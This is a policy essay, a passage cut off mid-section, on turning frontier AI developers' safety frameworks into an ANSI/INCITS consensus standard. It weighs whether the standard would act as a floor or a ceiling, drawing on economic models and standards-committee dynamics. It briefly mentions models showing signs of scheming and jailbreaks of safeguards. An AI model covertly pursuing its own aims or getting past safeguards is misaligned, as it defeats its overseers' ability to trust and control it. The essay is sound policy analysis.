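# Turning today's AI safety frameworks into a consensus standard: a floor or a ceiling for safety

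## From company safety frameworks to a consensus standard

A frontier safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes about its most capable models. It lists the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what the developer will do when a model shows them. The first frameworks appeared in late 2023, and within two years a dozen companies had each written their own.

In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private body that coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, announced work on turning this practice into a consensus standard, which is a document that interested parties agree on under a recognised standards body's rules. Such a standard is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a court gives it force. Some people expect it to improve safety practice at the weakest developers, while others expect it to entrench early and rather loose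 commitments and then certify them.

### What a framework contains

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that large AI developers founded in 2023 to work on safety, lists five elements that safety frameworks usually have: a process for identifying severe risks, thresholds that trigger action, tests of whether a model has reached a threshold, safeguards, and rules on who decides and who checks.

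A hypothetical developer concerned with one risk, help with biological weapons, shows how these fit together. The developer sets its threshold at a model that lets someone with a year or two of university biology produce a known pathogen they could not have produced with a search engine. Before release, staff ask the model questions about laboratory procedure. They then run a trial comparing novices who use the model with novices who have only the internet. If the group with the model does markedly better, the model has crossed the threshold. The developer must then train it to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, filter conversations, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft. A safety committee reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive decides whether to release the model.

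Nearly every phrase in that example leaves something to decide: how much better counts as "markedly" better, who picks the novices, how long they get, and whether the chief executive may release the model against the committee's advice. Two developers could publish policies of this form and behave very differently. The Frontier Model Forum reports growing agreement on the high-level structure of frameworks but significant variation in how companies carry them out.

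The structure of a safety framework is settled enough that METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has drafted a template for a hypothetical developer. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and mixes sample wording with placeholder sections. METR does not present it as its idea of a good framework. A developer could adopt the headings quickly, but filling in the thresholds is hard, and the safety of the result depends on them.

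### How the frameworks spread

The Frontier Model Forum traces the idea to three publications of late 2023: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and a primer by METR. It explains that ordinary risk management did not fit some of the dangers, because developers had to prepare for capabilities that no model yet had.

Governments then took up the idea. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish their own frameworks and to hold back a model altogether if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. The companies chose the thresholds themselves, and the commitments contained no penalty for exceeding them.

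By April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum counted twelve published frameworks, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NAVER, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. All but Magic and NVIDIA were among the sixteen original signatories, so six companies that had made the promise in Seoul did not have a framework on the list almost a year later. This matters for the dispute because a developer with no framework is the clearest case of a laggard, a company whose safety practice is well below that of its peers.

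New legislation increasingly builds these frameworks into reporting duties, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, counted three US states with framework statutes by August 2026. It wants the federal government to go further and hold every covered developer's published framework to minimum federal standards (ARI, 2026). A consensus standard is one obvious source for those minimums.

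### What makes a standard a consensus standard

Guide 2, a short guide to standardization terms from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, in which no important group among those concerned maintains its opposition on a substantial issue. The people seeking consensus must also have tried to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

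The definition leaves much to judgement. A member does not block consensus by objecting and then dropping the objection after hearing the reply, or by objecting to the end over the wording of a footnote. But if all the large developers, or all the outside safety researchers, kept objecting to a requirement on testing, the committee would struggle to claim consensus for it.

ANSI does not write standards itself. It accredits organisations that do, and holds them to a set of due-process rules called the Essential Requirements. Three of these rules bear on who gets their way:

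- Openness: anyone whom the standard would directly and materially affect may take part, and fees must not be an undue barrier.
- Balance: the committee should contain a spread of interests, such as producers, users and the general public. By custom no one category should hold a majority of the seats, and on a safety-related standard no more than a third.
- Lack of dominance: no person, company or category may use superior strength or numbers to shut out fair consideration of other views.

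The committee must also answer objections and offer an appeal. Under the one-third custom, the share of votes open to the companies whose conduct the standard describes could depend on whether a standard on frontier AI risk counts as safety-related. ANSI has not addressed this in its announcements of the project.

Balance rules limit votes, but they cannot make anyone attend. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, recruits members for standards work with a truism of the field: "standards are made by those in the room." Large companies can pay staff to sit on committees for years, which university groups and small charities usually cannot afford. The American government does not control the drafting either. NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards, describes the government as one participant among many in a system that the private sector leads.

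Once in the room, a committee settles how much a standard demands largely through its verbs. "Shall" marks a requirement: a developer that fails it does not conform. "Should" marks a recommendation, which a developer can ignore and still conform. Returning to the invented developer, a committee might write any of these:

1. The developer shall write down, before testing begins, the result that would count as crossing its threshold.
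2. The developer should have an outside group repeat the tests.
3. With its safeguards on, the model shall comply with no more than one in a thousand of an agreed set of dangerous requests.

Sentence 1 is a process requirement, which specifies a step to take. An auditor can check it by looking at a dated file, but a developer with a recklessly high threshold would pass. Sentence 2 would not affect the audit. Sentence 3 is a performance requirement, which specifies a result to reach, as a helmet standard does when it limits the shock that reaches the head in a drop test. It constrains developers far more, but it depends on an agreed set of requests and some reason to think that one in a thousand is the right number.

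Management-system standards mostly set requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, rather than for how its products perform. ISO 9001, on quality, is the best-known example, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the equivalent for AI. Certification to either doesn't show how safe a product is. Frontier frameworks fall somewhere between process and performance standards, because their capability thresholds look like performance requirements but the developer sets them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares the frameworks with international risk-management standards and finds both similarities and differences.

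### The project: INCITS 594202x

The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which is accredited by ANSI, will write the American standard. According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the project is designated INCITS 594202x and titled "Information Technology—Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". It covers risks to public safety and security that may be unique to the most advanced general-purpose systems, such as cyber and biological threats. It addresses the whole risk management process, starting with identifying risks. Judging by its title, it excludes harms that frontier models share with ordinary software.

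ANSI's July conference agenda, *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), describes the framework as drawing on the risk management processes that leading developers have published, which are the company frameworks discussed above. This is normal for a consensus standard, since committees tend to write down existing practice, and it is why the quality of that practice matters so much to the dispute.

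The project's most visible backer is the Frontier Model Forum. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the work in ANSI's announcement and moderated the July panel on it, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), written evidence to a congressional subcommittee, lists the Forum's six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six had published frameworks, so the companies whose frameworks supply the material for the standard also fund the body promoting it.

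Anyone from industry, government, academia or civil society may ask INCITS to take part. Its AI committee is the natural group to do the work, and the committee's chair, Rohit Israni of the firm CertientAI, spoke for the project when ANSI announced it. INCITS's *AI* page, which seems to date from about 2024, lists a vice-chair from Google and an international representative from Microsoft among the officers. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a participant list of similar age, shows a broader group that includes the tractor maker John Deere, the health provider Kaiser Permanente and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, as well as IBM, Intel and NVIDIA. Frontier developers start with seats, staff and most of the relevant knowledge, though none of this proves that they will control the text.

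Meserole dates the project's record at INCITS to 14 May 2026. The July agenda calls the framework "newly approved", which almost certainly refers to approval of the project. The "x" in the designation is a placeholder for the publication year, which is not yet known. Under INCITS's *Organization, Policies and Procedures* (2021), approval of the project proposal is the first milestone in a standard's development, initial public review is the fourth, and approval by the executive board is the fifth. There is no sign yet that the project has reached public review.

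No draft appears to be public as of December 2026. ANSI's June and July notices mention none, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed none as of September. People on both sides of the dispute are therefore arguing about a text they have probably not seen, and nobody outside the committee can count its mandatory requirements.

ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026) reports that speakers on the July panel discussed using capability thresholds and threat modelling (working out who might do harm with a model, and how) in place of empirical data that does not yet exist. They also discussed how to certify systems that change after certification, and how to write a standard abstract enough to last. Making the wording last can weaken the standard. "The developer shall set thresholds for severe risks" could stand unchanged for thirty years because it commits the developer to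 so little. A requirement with a specific number would be stricter but would go out of date sooner. If the committee puts durability first, it will probably produce a standard closer to ISO 9001 than to a helmet test.

### Related efforts

Two other projects could shape what the American standard comes to mean. The joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, SC 42, has opened a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) names James Gealy of SaferAI, a French non-profit that models AI risk, as the project's leader. A preliminary work item is exploratory and may never become a standard. But the project is closely linked to the American work, because the INCITS AI committee also advises on the US position in SC 42.

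The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found and the Linux Foundation hosts, is working at a more detailed level. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that Appia will turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria that outside assessors can apply. If the INCITS text turns out to be abstract, such criteria would determine how strict it is in practice. For example, if the standard says only "shall test" and a criterion requires the trial to have at least forty participants, whoever wrote the criterion has decided more than the committee. OpenAI's account is a founder's description of plans, and it says little about how much weight developers, assessors and outsiders will each have in writing the criteria.

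In October 2026 the White House and some of the leading AI companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes it as a path towards a self-regulation standard and considers it in many ways a positive step. A rule that a government and a few companies agree on does not have to meet requirements for openness, balance and appeal, so it could arrive sooner than the INCITS standard, but fewer people would have a say in it.

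### Floors and ceilings

A standard works as a floor when every developer must meet it and any developer may exceed it. It works as a ceiling when developers are not required to go beyond it, or in practice don't because meeting it counts as enough. The same sentence in a standard can be a floor for one company and a ceiling for another, though people often argue as if the whole document had to be one or the other.

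Suppose three developers differ in how long they let outside experts test a model before release. The most careful allows 30 days, the middle one 10, and the least careful none. A standard is then published with the requirement "The developer shall allow at least 10 days of outside testing", and all three decide to conform.

| Days of outside testing | Before the standard | After, if the careful developer keeps its practice | After, if it drops to the minimum |
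| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful developer | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Middle developer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Laggard | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 13.3 | 16.7 | 10 |

In both "after" columns, the laggard has gone from no testing to 10 days, so the floor has worked. In the last column, the careful developer has also cut its testing by two thirds, and the average is lower than before the standard. The two cases differ only in how the careful developer responds to the same wording, and readers can't tell that response from the standard itself.

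Time and law complicate the picture, and four outcomes need separating.

The floor may rise, for example if the committee learns that 10 days is too short and raises the figure to 20, then 30. Some rules and pressures, usually called ratchets, allow movement only in this direction.

The floor may stay at 10 days while models grow more capable and need more testing, so that 10 days covers less of the danger every year. Lock-in occurs when a written practice stays in place after better ones are discovered because changing it is slow or costly. The careful developer may keep testing for 30 days throughout. The harm comes from the laggard, who can still meet the standard by testing for only 10.

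The law may turn the 10-day rule into a ceiling. Congress could adopt the rule and bar states from requiring more, which is a form of preemption (federal law displacing state law). It could also create a safe harbour, which would legally protect developers who follow the standard. A developer could still allow 30 days in either case, but this kind of preemption would stop states from requiring it, and a safe harbour would remove some of the developer's reasons to do so voluntarily.

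Habit may also turn the standard into a ceiling, even without a statute. Customers, insurers and boards start asking for the certificate, which looks the same whether the developer allowed 10 days or 30. The extra 20 days cost money and delay the release, and in time someone in the company questions the need for them. This outcome is the hardest to detect. A revision is visible in the standard's text and preemption is visible in a statute, but a ceiling set by habit is visible only when companies do less than they used to, and only if someone recorded their earlier practice.

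These outcomes can also occur together. A figure that is never updated could be a weak floor for the laggard and, after preemption, the most that any state may demand.

How bad the result in the table's last column is depends on which models pose the danger. If a single badly guarded model from any developer is enough for a catastrophe, the lowest figure matters most, and raising it from 0 days to 10 may justify the loss at the top. If the gravest risks appear first in the most capable model, the practice of the company that built it matters most. That company may be the careful one, in which case its drop from 30 days to 10 comes where it does the most damage. Or it may be the laggard, because the developer with the strongest model doesn't necessarily have the strongest safety practice.

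## The case for writing the standard now

People who want a standard soon worry mainly about the developers with the weakest practice, and about the pressure those developers put on everyone else. The Frontier Model Forum makes this case for its member companies. Outside the companies, the October 2025 memo *Safety Frameworks and Standards* sets out what a future standard should contain. Marta Ziosi of the University of Oxford wrote it with 22 co-authors, including James Gealy of the ISO project on AI safety. Earlier in 2025, in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposed standardising the capabilities that developers test for.

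None of them proposes an immediate mandate. The Forum has a policy against lobbying. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) called further work on practices and standards essential but didn't ask Congress to require anything. The Oxford memo sets no deadline. Pistillo comes closest to urging speed, since he thought companies could start agreeing on shared tests immediately and leave the formal standard for later.

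### Reaching developers that have no framework

In early 2025 Pistillo observed that some developers had structured frameworks while others had committed to no precautions. He also expected the number of frontier developers to grow, because capable models were getting cheaper to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just reported training a competitive model for about $5.6 million.

A newcomer like that may employ nobody who could write a framework, but it could adopt a published standard. More usefully, others could require it to do so. A law, a purchasing contract or an insurance policy can require conformity with a named standard in a single line, whereas a requirement for "a framework as good as the better ones" would lead to arguments about which those are. Pistillo suggested that company policies and future laws could both incorporate standardised tests by reference.

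A standard would not bind laggards by itself, and it is uncertain whether anyone will demand that they follow it. A company that gives its model away, for instance, may have no customer in a position to insist. But a standard would make it easier for a legislature, a customer or an insurer to hold laggards to it.

### Stopping a gradual retreat

Another argument concerns companies that already have frameworks. To decide whether a model is safe enough to release, a developer has to compare its risk with some reference point. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two options. The developer can use the level of risk at a fixed date, such as 2023 (a static baseline), or consider how much the model adds to the risk from tools people can already get (marginal risk).

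The Forum doubts that a developer could keep to a static baseline without industry-wide or international standards, because rivals with looser safeguards would gain on it. A limit on marginal risk is easier to keep to, but its baseline moves, and the Forum warns of "risk creep". Suppose every developer may release a model that adds no more than 5% to existing risk, and ten releases in a row each add 4%. All ten are within the limit, but total risk has risen by 48%. A single reckless release can raise the baseline for everyone even faster.

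As of June 2025, three of the largest developers had clauses that let them respond to what rivals did:

- OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if another company had released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. It first had to confirm that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it had to acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.
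- Google wrote that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, since the social value of certain measures falls sharply if few companies apply them.
- Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model's risk, but could reconsider its required safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It promised to remain more conservative than that rival and to push for regulation.

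The companies state these clauses openly and have built in some protection. Still, the clauses make each company's safeguards depend partly on those of its least careful competitor, and each company could loosen its rules while truthfully saying that another had done so first. A common standard is supposed to prevent this, because no major developer would fall behind the others by meeting a requirement that they must all meet.

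The Frontier Model Forum's own advice makes it harder to rely on a standard to stop the retreat. In September 2025, the Forum commented on a standard for testing AI that NIST was drafting, and asked for more detail on marginal-risk approaches (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). If a standard told developers to measure their models against whatever is already available, the baseline would keep moving, and every developer could conform while risk rose. To stop the retreat, the committee would have to tie the baseline to a fixed date.

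### Tests that two observers would score alike

Vague thresholds also make the frameworks hard for outsiders to check. Pistillo gives the example of "meaningfully improved assistance" with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, a phrase from the first version of OpenAI's framework. He cites the British government's advice that a threshold should be specific enough for several observers with the same information to agree on whether a model has met it. Auditors, insurers setting premiums and customers choosing between suppliers need at least that much precision.

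His remedy is to test for what he calls precursory capabilities, the smaller skills a model would need before it could do the dangerous thing. For the hypothetical developer worried about biological weapons, one might be working out from a novice's description why a laboratory culture died. A standards body would publish a list of such skills for each danger, ordered from furthest from the danger to closest. Each company would then choose which skills trigger precautions and say in advance what those precautions are.

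Pistillo pairs the list with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system used in a particular setting is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A company that found a listed skill in its model would have to make a convincing safety case or stop scaling and deploying the model. A weak case would lead the company to strengthen the safeguards in its framework, but it wouldn't change the standard. Pistillo thought existing frameworks lacked a trigger like this for revision.

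Pistillo considers several objections. Researchers may understand capabilities too poorly to break them into parts, experts may never agree on the parts, and models may change before anyone finishes the list. An ISO standard usually takes about three years, and it might be easier just to define "meaningfully improved assistance" properly. He replies that experts can begin with the parts they agree on, and that the Frontier Model Forum could settle a first version quickly and pass it to the formal bodies. There is a precedent in SERT, a server energy efficiency test that an industry consortium developed before it went into an ISO/IEC standard.

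The reply works best for dangers whose steps are well known, as with some biological weapons, and less well for dangers that nobody has listed yet. Pistillo himself notes that OpenAI wrote its first framework when GPT-4 was its latest public model, and that the next year's models showed signs of scheming (covertly pursuing their own aims), which the framework did not cover. A standard list could fall behind in the same way. His scheme also lets each company draw its own line on the list, so a reckless company could draw it very late, though outsiders would be able to see that it had.

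Shared terms would help with comparison more generally. The Oxford memo notes that Amazon has one threshold for each type of risk while OpenAI has two, "high" and "critical", and that outsiders can't tell whether tiers in different frameworks, or even within one, stand for equal amounts of risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* makes a similar case for its new severity scale for jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards), arguing that two organisations without a common method may rate the same jailbreak differently. When companies run different tests under different names, mistakes can go unnoticed. If two companies run the same test on similar models and get opposite answers, at least one of them has probably made a mistake, and they can look for it.

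### What the frameworks and the ISO standards each lack

The existing international standards on risk management predate general-purpose AI. In its comment to NIST, the Frontier Model Forum contrasts general-purpose models with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, whose developers know roughly how it can go wrong. A general-purpose model accepts almost any request, and its developers can't list beforehand everything it might be able to do. The Forum therefore wants separate guidance for such models, which would extend the ISO and IEC standards and eventually feed into the work of their joint subcommittee, SC 42.

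*Safety Frameworks and Standards* adds evidence for this argument. Ziosi and her co-authors compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. They also drew on guidance for writing safety standards and on the standard for medical devices. They found gaps in both the companies' frameworks and the standards at almost every step of risk management.

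| Step | What the frameworks tend to lack | What the standards tend to lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisation | A commitment to enough staff and money; a way of checking that updates improve anything | Channels for reporting serious incidents; testing by outsiders |
| Setting limits | Reasons for the chosen thresholds; a link to how likely and how severe the harm is | Rules for a model with no single intended use |
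| Finding risks | A method for finding risks that are not already on the list; any account of what the company does not know | Techniques that anyone has tried much on frontier AI |
| Analysing risks | A way of turning test scores into an estimate of risk, or of combining several tests | Early signs that trigger deeper testing |
| Reducing risks | A plan for putting safeguards in place and judging the risk that remains | Measures suited to AI, such as misuse filters and staged release |

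The gap over limits is the widest. Aviation authorities accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Anyone who disagrees with that figure knows what they are disagreeing with. AI frameworks mostly describe a frightening scenario in words and promise to act before a model makes it possible. They seldom say how probable the scenario has to be, or why the line falls where it does. (The companies may have worked this out internally, which the memo allows for.)

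The memo recommends combining the discipline of the standards with the content of the frameworks. This is a good argument for writing a standard, though a committee can't fill all the gaps by drafting. A rule that developers must justify their thresholds would be another process requirement, and a poor justification would satisfy it. Nobody yet has data comparable to aviation's accident record from which to derive the right thresholds. But the rule would still have some value, because a bad justification is easier to challenge when outsiders can read it.

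### What a minimum does to the better firm

The arguments so far assume that a floor can make the weakest developers safer without making the best less safe. Economists have studied this kind of question with models in which one firm sells a better product than another. The best-known favourable result is in Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991). In his model, firms pay a fixed cost for quality and compete on both quality and price. A minimum standard makes the weaker firm improve, and the stronger firm improves too, even though it already met the standard.

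A small market of this type, with invented numbers, shows why. There are 1,000 possible buyers, who each buy one unit or none. They differ in what they will pay for a point of quality, spread evenly from nothing to $1. A product with quality q costs q²/2 dollars to develop, however many units the firm sells, so 100 points cost $5,000 and 200 points cost $20,000. The firms choose their qualities first and their prices second. If the better product has quality H and the worse one L, price competition leaves the better firm with revenue of

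1,000 × 4H²(H − L) / (4H − L)²

With no rule, the leader settles at 253 points and the laggard at 48. The laggard stays low partly to keep its product different from the leader's, because the more alike the two products are, the harder the firms have to compete on price.

At 253 points, one more point would cost the leader about $253 and bring in about $253, so it stops there. Now a regulator sets a floor of 80, and the laggard moves up to meet it, which narrows the leader's lead. By the formula, a point beyond 253 would now bring the leader about $260, because extending a lead is worth more when the rival is close. The leader therefore keeps adding points until the next one would cost as much as it brings in, at about 260 points.

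| | No floor | Floor of 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's quality | 253 | 260 |
| Laggard's quality | 48 | 80 |
| Leader's price | $108 | $97 |
| Laggard's price | $10 | $15 |
| Buyers served | 787 | 813 |
| Leader's profit | $24,400 | $19,000 |
| Laggard's profit | $1,500 | $900 |
| Net gain to buyers | $43,200 | $52,800 |

Buyers benefit from this, but both firms make less profit. The leader's quality rises by only about 2.5%, while the laggard's rises by two thirds. In the earlier example of outside testing, a careful developer that responded in proportion would go from 30 days of testing to just under 31. The floor also can't go much higher, because above about 96 points the laggard would make a loss and leave the market.

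### How far the result holds

In Ronnen's model, firms compete on price. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, studied firms that choose how much to sell and let the price adjust. He found that a mild floor then reduces total welfare, the combined gains of buyers and firms. This reverses Ronnen's result on welfare, though quality can still rise.

*Minimum Quality Standard Under Cournot Competition and Pollution* (Lambertini and Tampieri, 2011) solves a numerical case with the same buyers and costs as the market above. When the firms compete in quantities without a floor, the leader chooses 252 points and the laggard 90. This kind of competition is milder, so the laggard has less reason to choose a low level and a floor has less to correct. A floor of 99 raises the laggard to 99 and the leader by less than half a point. Buyers gain around $900, but the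 firms lose around $1,300.

Lambertini and Tampieri then added harm to third parties, which is closer to the problem with AI. Each sale causes some pollution, and the total damage grows with the square of the number of units sold. Once they count this damage, the same floor raises welfare slightly, from $9,750 to $9,810. The floor helps because firms sell a little less, and pollution in this model depends only on how much they sell. With AI, the danger to third parties depends on how safe each model is, so a floor on safety would act on the harm directly. Ronnen's results also favour a minimum standard where better products benefit people who didn't buy them, as safety products do.

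It is unclear whether competition in frontier AI is closer to price or quantity competition. Developers publish prices, as in Ronnen's model, but they have to secure computing capacity long before they sell anything, which is more like Valletti's. There are also more than two developers. Pezzino extended the quantity model to three firms and found that a floor raised average quality but lowered welfare if all three were domestic. He contrasts the rise in quality with earlier results for price competition among more than two firms, so Ronnen's two-firm finding may not hold with more firms.

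The more serious problem is that these models assume buyers see quality and pay for it. A company that buys access to a frontier AI model pays for good code or good analysis. If the developer also makes the model useless to someone planning an attack, most of the benefit goes to people who are not customers. In the worked example, the leader climbs from 253 to 260 because buyers will pay for the extra points. If they paid nothing for safety, each extra point would only add cost, and the leader would drop to whatever the floor required, which is the outcome advocates of a standard most need to avoid.

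A less extreme version is also discouraging. *Minimum quality standards and market dominance in vertically differentiated duopoly* (Kuhn, 2007) gives every product a basic usefulness in addition to its quality. As buyers care more about basic usefulness relative to quality, the lower-quality firm gains the larger market share and then also the larger profit. If capability corresponds to basic usefulness and safety to quality, the less safe developer earns more once buyers care enough about capability relative to safety.

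Some developers go beyond what their customers pay for. They may fear lawsuits, want government contracts, or employ people who would leave if the company became careless. Those motives may or may not survive the arrival of a standard, and Ronnen's mechanism doesn't predict which. The economics supports the advocates' claim that a standard would improve the laggards, provided that somebody enforces the floor, and harm to third parties strengthens that claim. But the economics gives advocates little reason to expect the leaders to improve.

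Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, also find that a floor raises the quality of both firms. But if the higher-quality firm can commit to a quality level before the regulator writes the rule, the regulator chooses a weaker standard and welfare falls. This could be a reason to write the standard before the leading AI developers commit to fixed practices. It may be a little late for that, as they have already published their frameworks, but these are weak commitments because the companies can rewrite them whenever they like.

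### When the industry sets its own standard

In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland studied markets where buyers can't judge quality, which is closer to the position of most AI users. Good and bad sellers get the same price, so good sellers leave and average quality falls. Leland showed that a minimum standard sometimes helps. He also found that a profession or industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high, because a strict standard keeps competitors out and lets existing sellers charge more.

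Later readers have qualified this. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, the profession sets the standard either too high or too low, and Leland thought certification, which informs buyers without barring anyone from selling, would probably be better than licensing. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable, but he showed that under a different assumption about suppliers' costs, quality is not generally too low without one.

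Leland's result assumes that quality is a single scale, so that a rule that is hard for newcomers to meet also demands good work. It therefore offers limited reassurance to anyone who fears that AI companies will write themselves a loose standard. A frontier AI standard has many requirements, and the ones hardest for newcomers to meet may not do the most for safety. Requiring extensive documentation and a full-time risk officer costs a large developer very little and a start-up a great deal, whereas having to withhold a dangerous model could cost the large developer billions. Incumbents on the committee would have a commercial reason to be strict about paperwork and lenient about releases, and the resulting standard would be too high in Leland's sense while doing little for safety.

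## The case that a standard written now would hold safety down

Sceptics of an early standard worry about the same committee. Companies that help write the standard that will bind them can keep it close to what they already do, and it becomes hard to replace once auditors and legislators rely on it. Most of the work behind this view predates the INCITS project or concerns other technologies. The view rests on several arguments, some much stronger than others.

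### Who has to agree

Suppose five developers allow outside experts 30, 20, 10, 5 and 0 days to test a model before release. A committee must choose N in the requirement "The developer shall allow at least N days of outside testing". Each developer votes for any number up to its current practice and against anything higher. Some versions of the committee also include ten members who aren't developers (five customers and insurers, five researchers and public-interest groups), who vote for any number up to 30.

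| Committee | Votes required | Highest N that passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five developers, unanimity | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| Five developers, two-thirds majority | 4 of 5 | 5 |
| Five developers and ten outsiders, two-thirds majority | 10 of 15 | 30 |
| The same, but only three outsiders keep attending | 6 of 8 | 10 |

Under a unanimity rule, the developer that allows no testing decides for everyone. A two-thirds rule overrides that developer, but it requires four developers to agree, which gives a veto to the one that allows 5 days.

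In practice, voting rules usually require more than a simple majority but less than unanimity. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) give examples in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*. ISO let two-thirds of its participating members approve a draft, but told committees to make every attempt to resolve negative votes. OASIS, a consortium for software standards, required two-thirds in favour and no more than a quarter against. Under either rule, a group of five developers would need four votes in favour to approve a standard.

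The usual reply is that balance rules stop companies from controlling the text, and in the example they make a large difference. With all ten outsiders voting, the committee could require 30 days. But four of the five developers would still object, so the requirement would not have consensus. If the chair wants at least three developers to agree, the requirement falls to 10 days. That would improve practice at the two weakest developers and require no change from the other three.

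The number also falls to 10 if most of the outsiders stop coming, which is a realistic worry. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with AI standards. One said large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five. Another thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the process. Some said large companies also place experts on several countries' national committees, which matters because each country has one vote in ISO and IEC.

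Seats for civil society therefore help only if someone pays for the people in them. Interviewees wanted small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from poorer countries, and found few examples of such funding. NIST and Britain's AI Standards Hub have tried collecting comments from a wider public and passing them to the committees, though some civil-society interviewees doubted that anything short of full membership would give them real influence. Wider participation also slowed the work when members who could attend only occasionally were replaced by new ones, who reopened questions that the committee had nearly settled.

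The example's assumption about voting is crude. A careful developer might back a strict number to burden its rivals, as in Leland's account of professions that set their own standards. A careless one might vote for 30 days because it does not intend to follow a voluntary standard, or it might not take part at all. Roberts and Ziosi heard in their interviews that several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the formal standards bodies. If the developer with no testing is absent, the other four can agree on 5 days even if the vote must be unanimous, but the company that most needs the rule will not have agreed to it.

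### Waiting for the other side to give in

Committees spend most of their time arguing and vote at the end. Farrell and Simcoe (2012) treat the argument as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up.

In their model, two companies each sponsor a proposal, and each knows the quality of its own but not of its rival's. They can't pay each other off or split the difference. When one concedes, both benefit from having a standard, in proportion to the quality of the proposal that won, but the winner gets more. If the winner gets W for each point of quality and the loser gets L, the vested interest is

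v = (W − L) / L

A company with a good proposal holds out longer because it gains more from winning, while what it gets by conceding depends only on the rival's proposal. The better proposal therefore always wins eventually, but the delay is a problem, and it grows as v rises.

Suppose a proposal's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The equations then give the following average results, scored by the quality of the winning proposal with a deduction for delay:

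| How the committee decides | Winner gets twice as much as the loser (v = 1) | Winner gets three times as much (v = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The better proposal wins at once (the ideal) | 67 | 67 |
| The sides hold out until one concedes | 53 | 46 |
| The chair tosses a coin on the first day | 50 | 50 |
| A neutral member tosses a coin if the deadlock lasts too long | 57 | 55 |

If the benefit shrinks by about 10% with each year of waiting, the sides hold out for an average of 2.3 years when v is 1 and 4.5 years when v is 2. In the second case, the committee would have done better to toss a coin on the first day. When technology moves faster, the benefit shrinks faster and the sides give in sooner, but they lose the same share of it.

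The last row of the table gives some support to the defenders of consensus. The neutral member only has to know when to end the argument (after about 14 months in the first case and 10 in the second), not which proposal is better. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that a committee could get much the same effect by giving neutral participants a deciding vote. An underfunded public-interest group could cast that vote without matching the companies' expertise.

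A government AI safety institute is another candidate. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that these institutes are particularly well placed to contribute because they have technical staff, can convene others, and are part of government. But Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' ties to the standards bodies appeared weak.

For AI safety, the most doubtful assumption in the model is that both companies prefer either proposal to having no standard. This is reasonable for plugs or file formats, because products that don't work together are worth less to everyone. But AI models work without a shared safety standard, and a developer with no outside testing may prefer to keep it that way. Such a developer loses nothing from delay, so it can hold out indefinitely. A war of attrition favors the company that minds waiting least, which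 on a safety committee may well be the one least interested in safety. Farrell and Simcoe also count only the sponsors' benefits, so their scores leave out any harm to the public while the committee argues.

### What commercial stakes did to Internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards the Internet runs on, began in 1986 as a small group of mostly academic and government researchers. The private sector's share of participants then grew, from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001.

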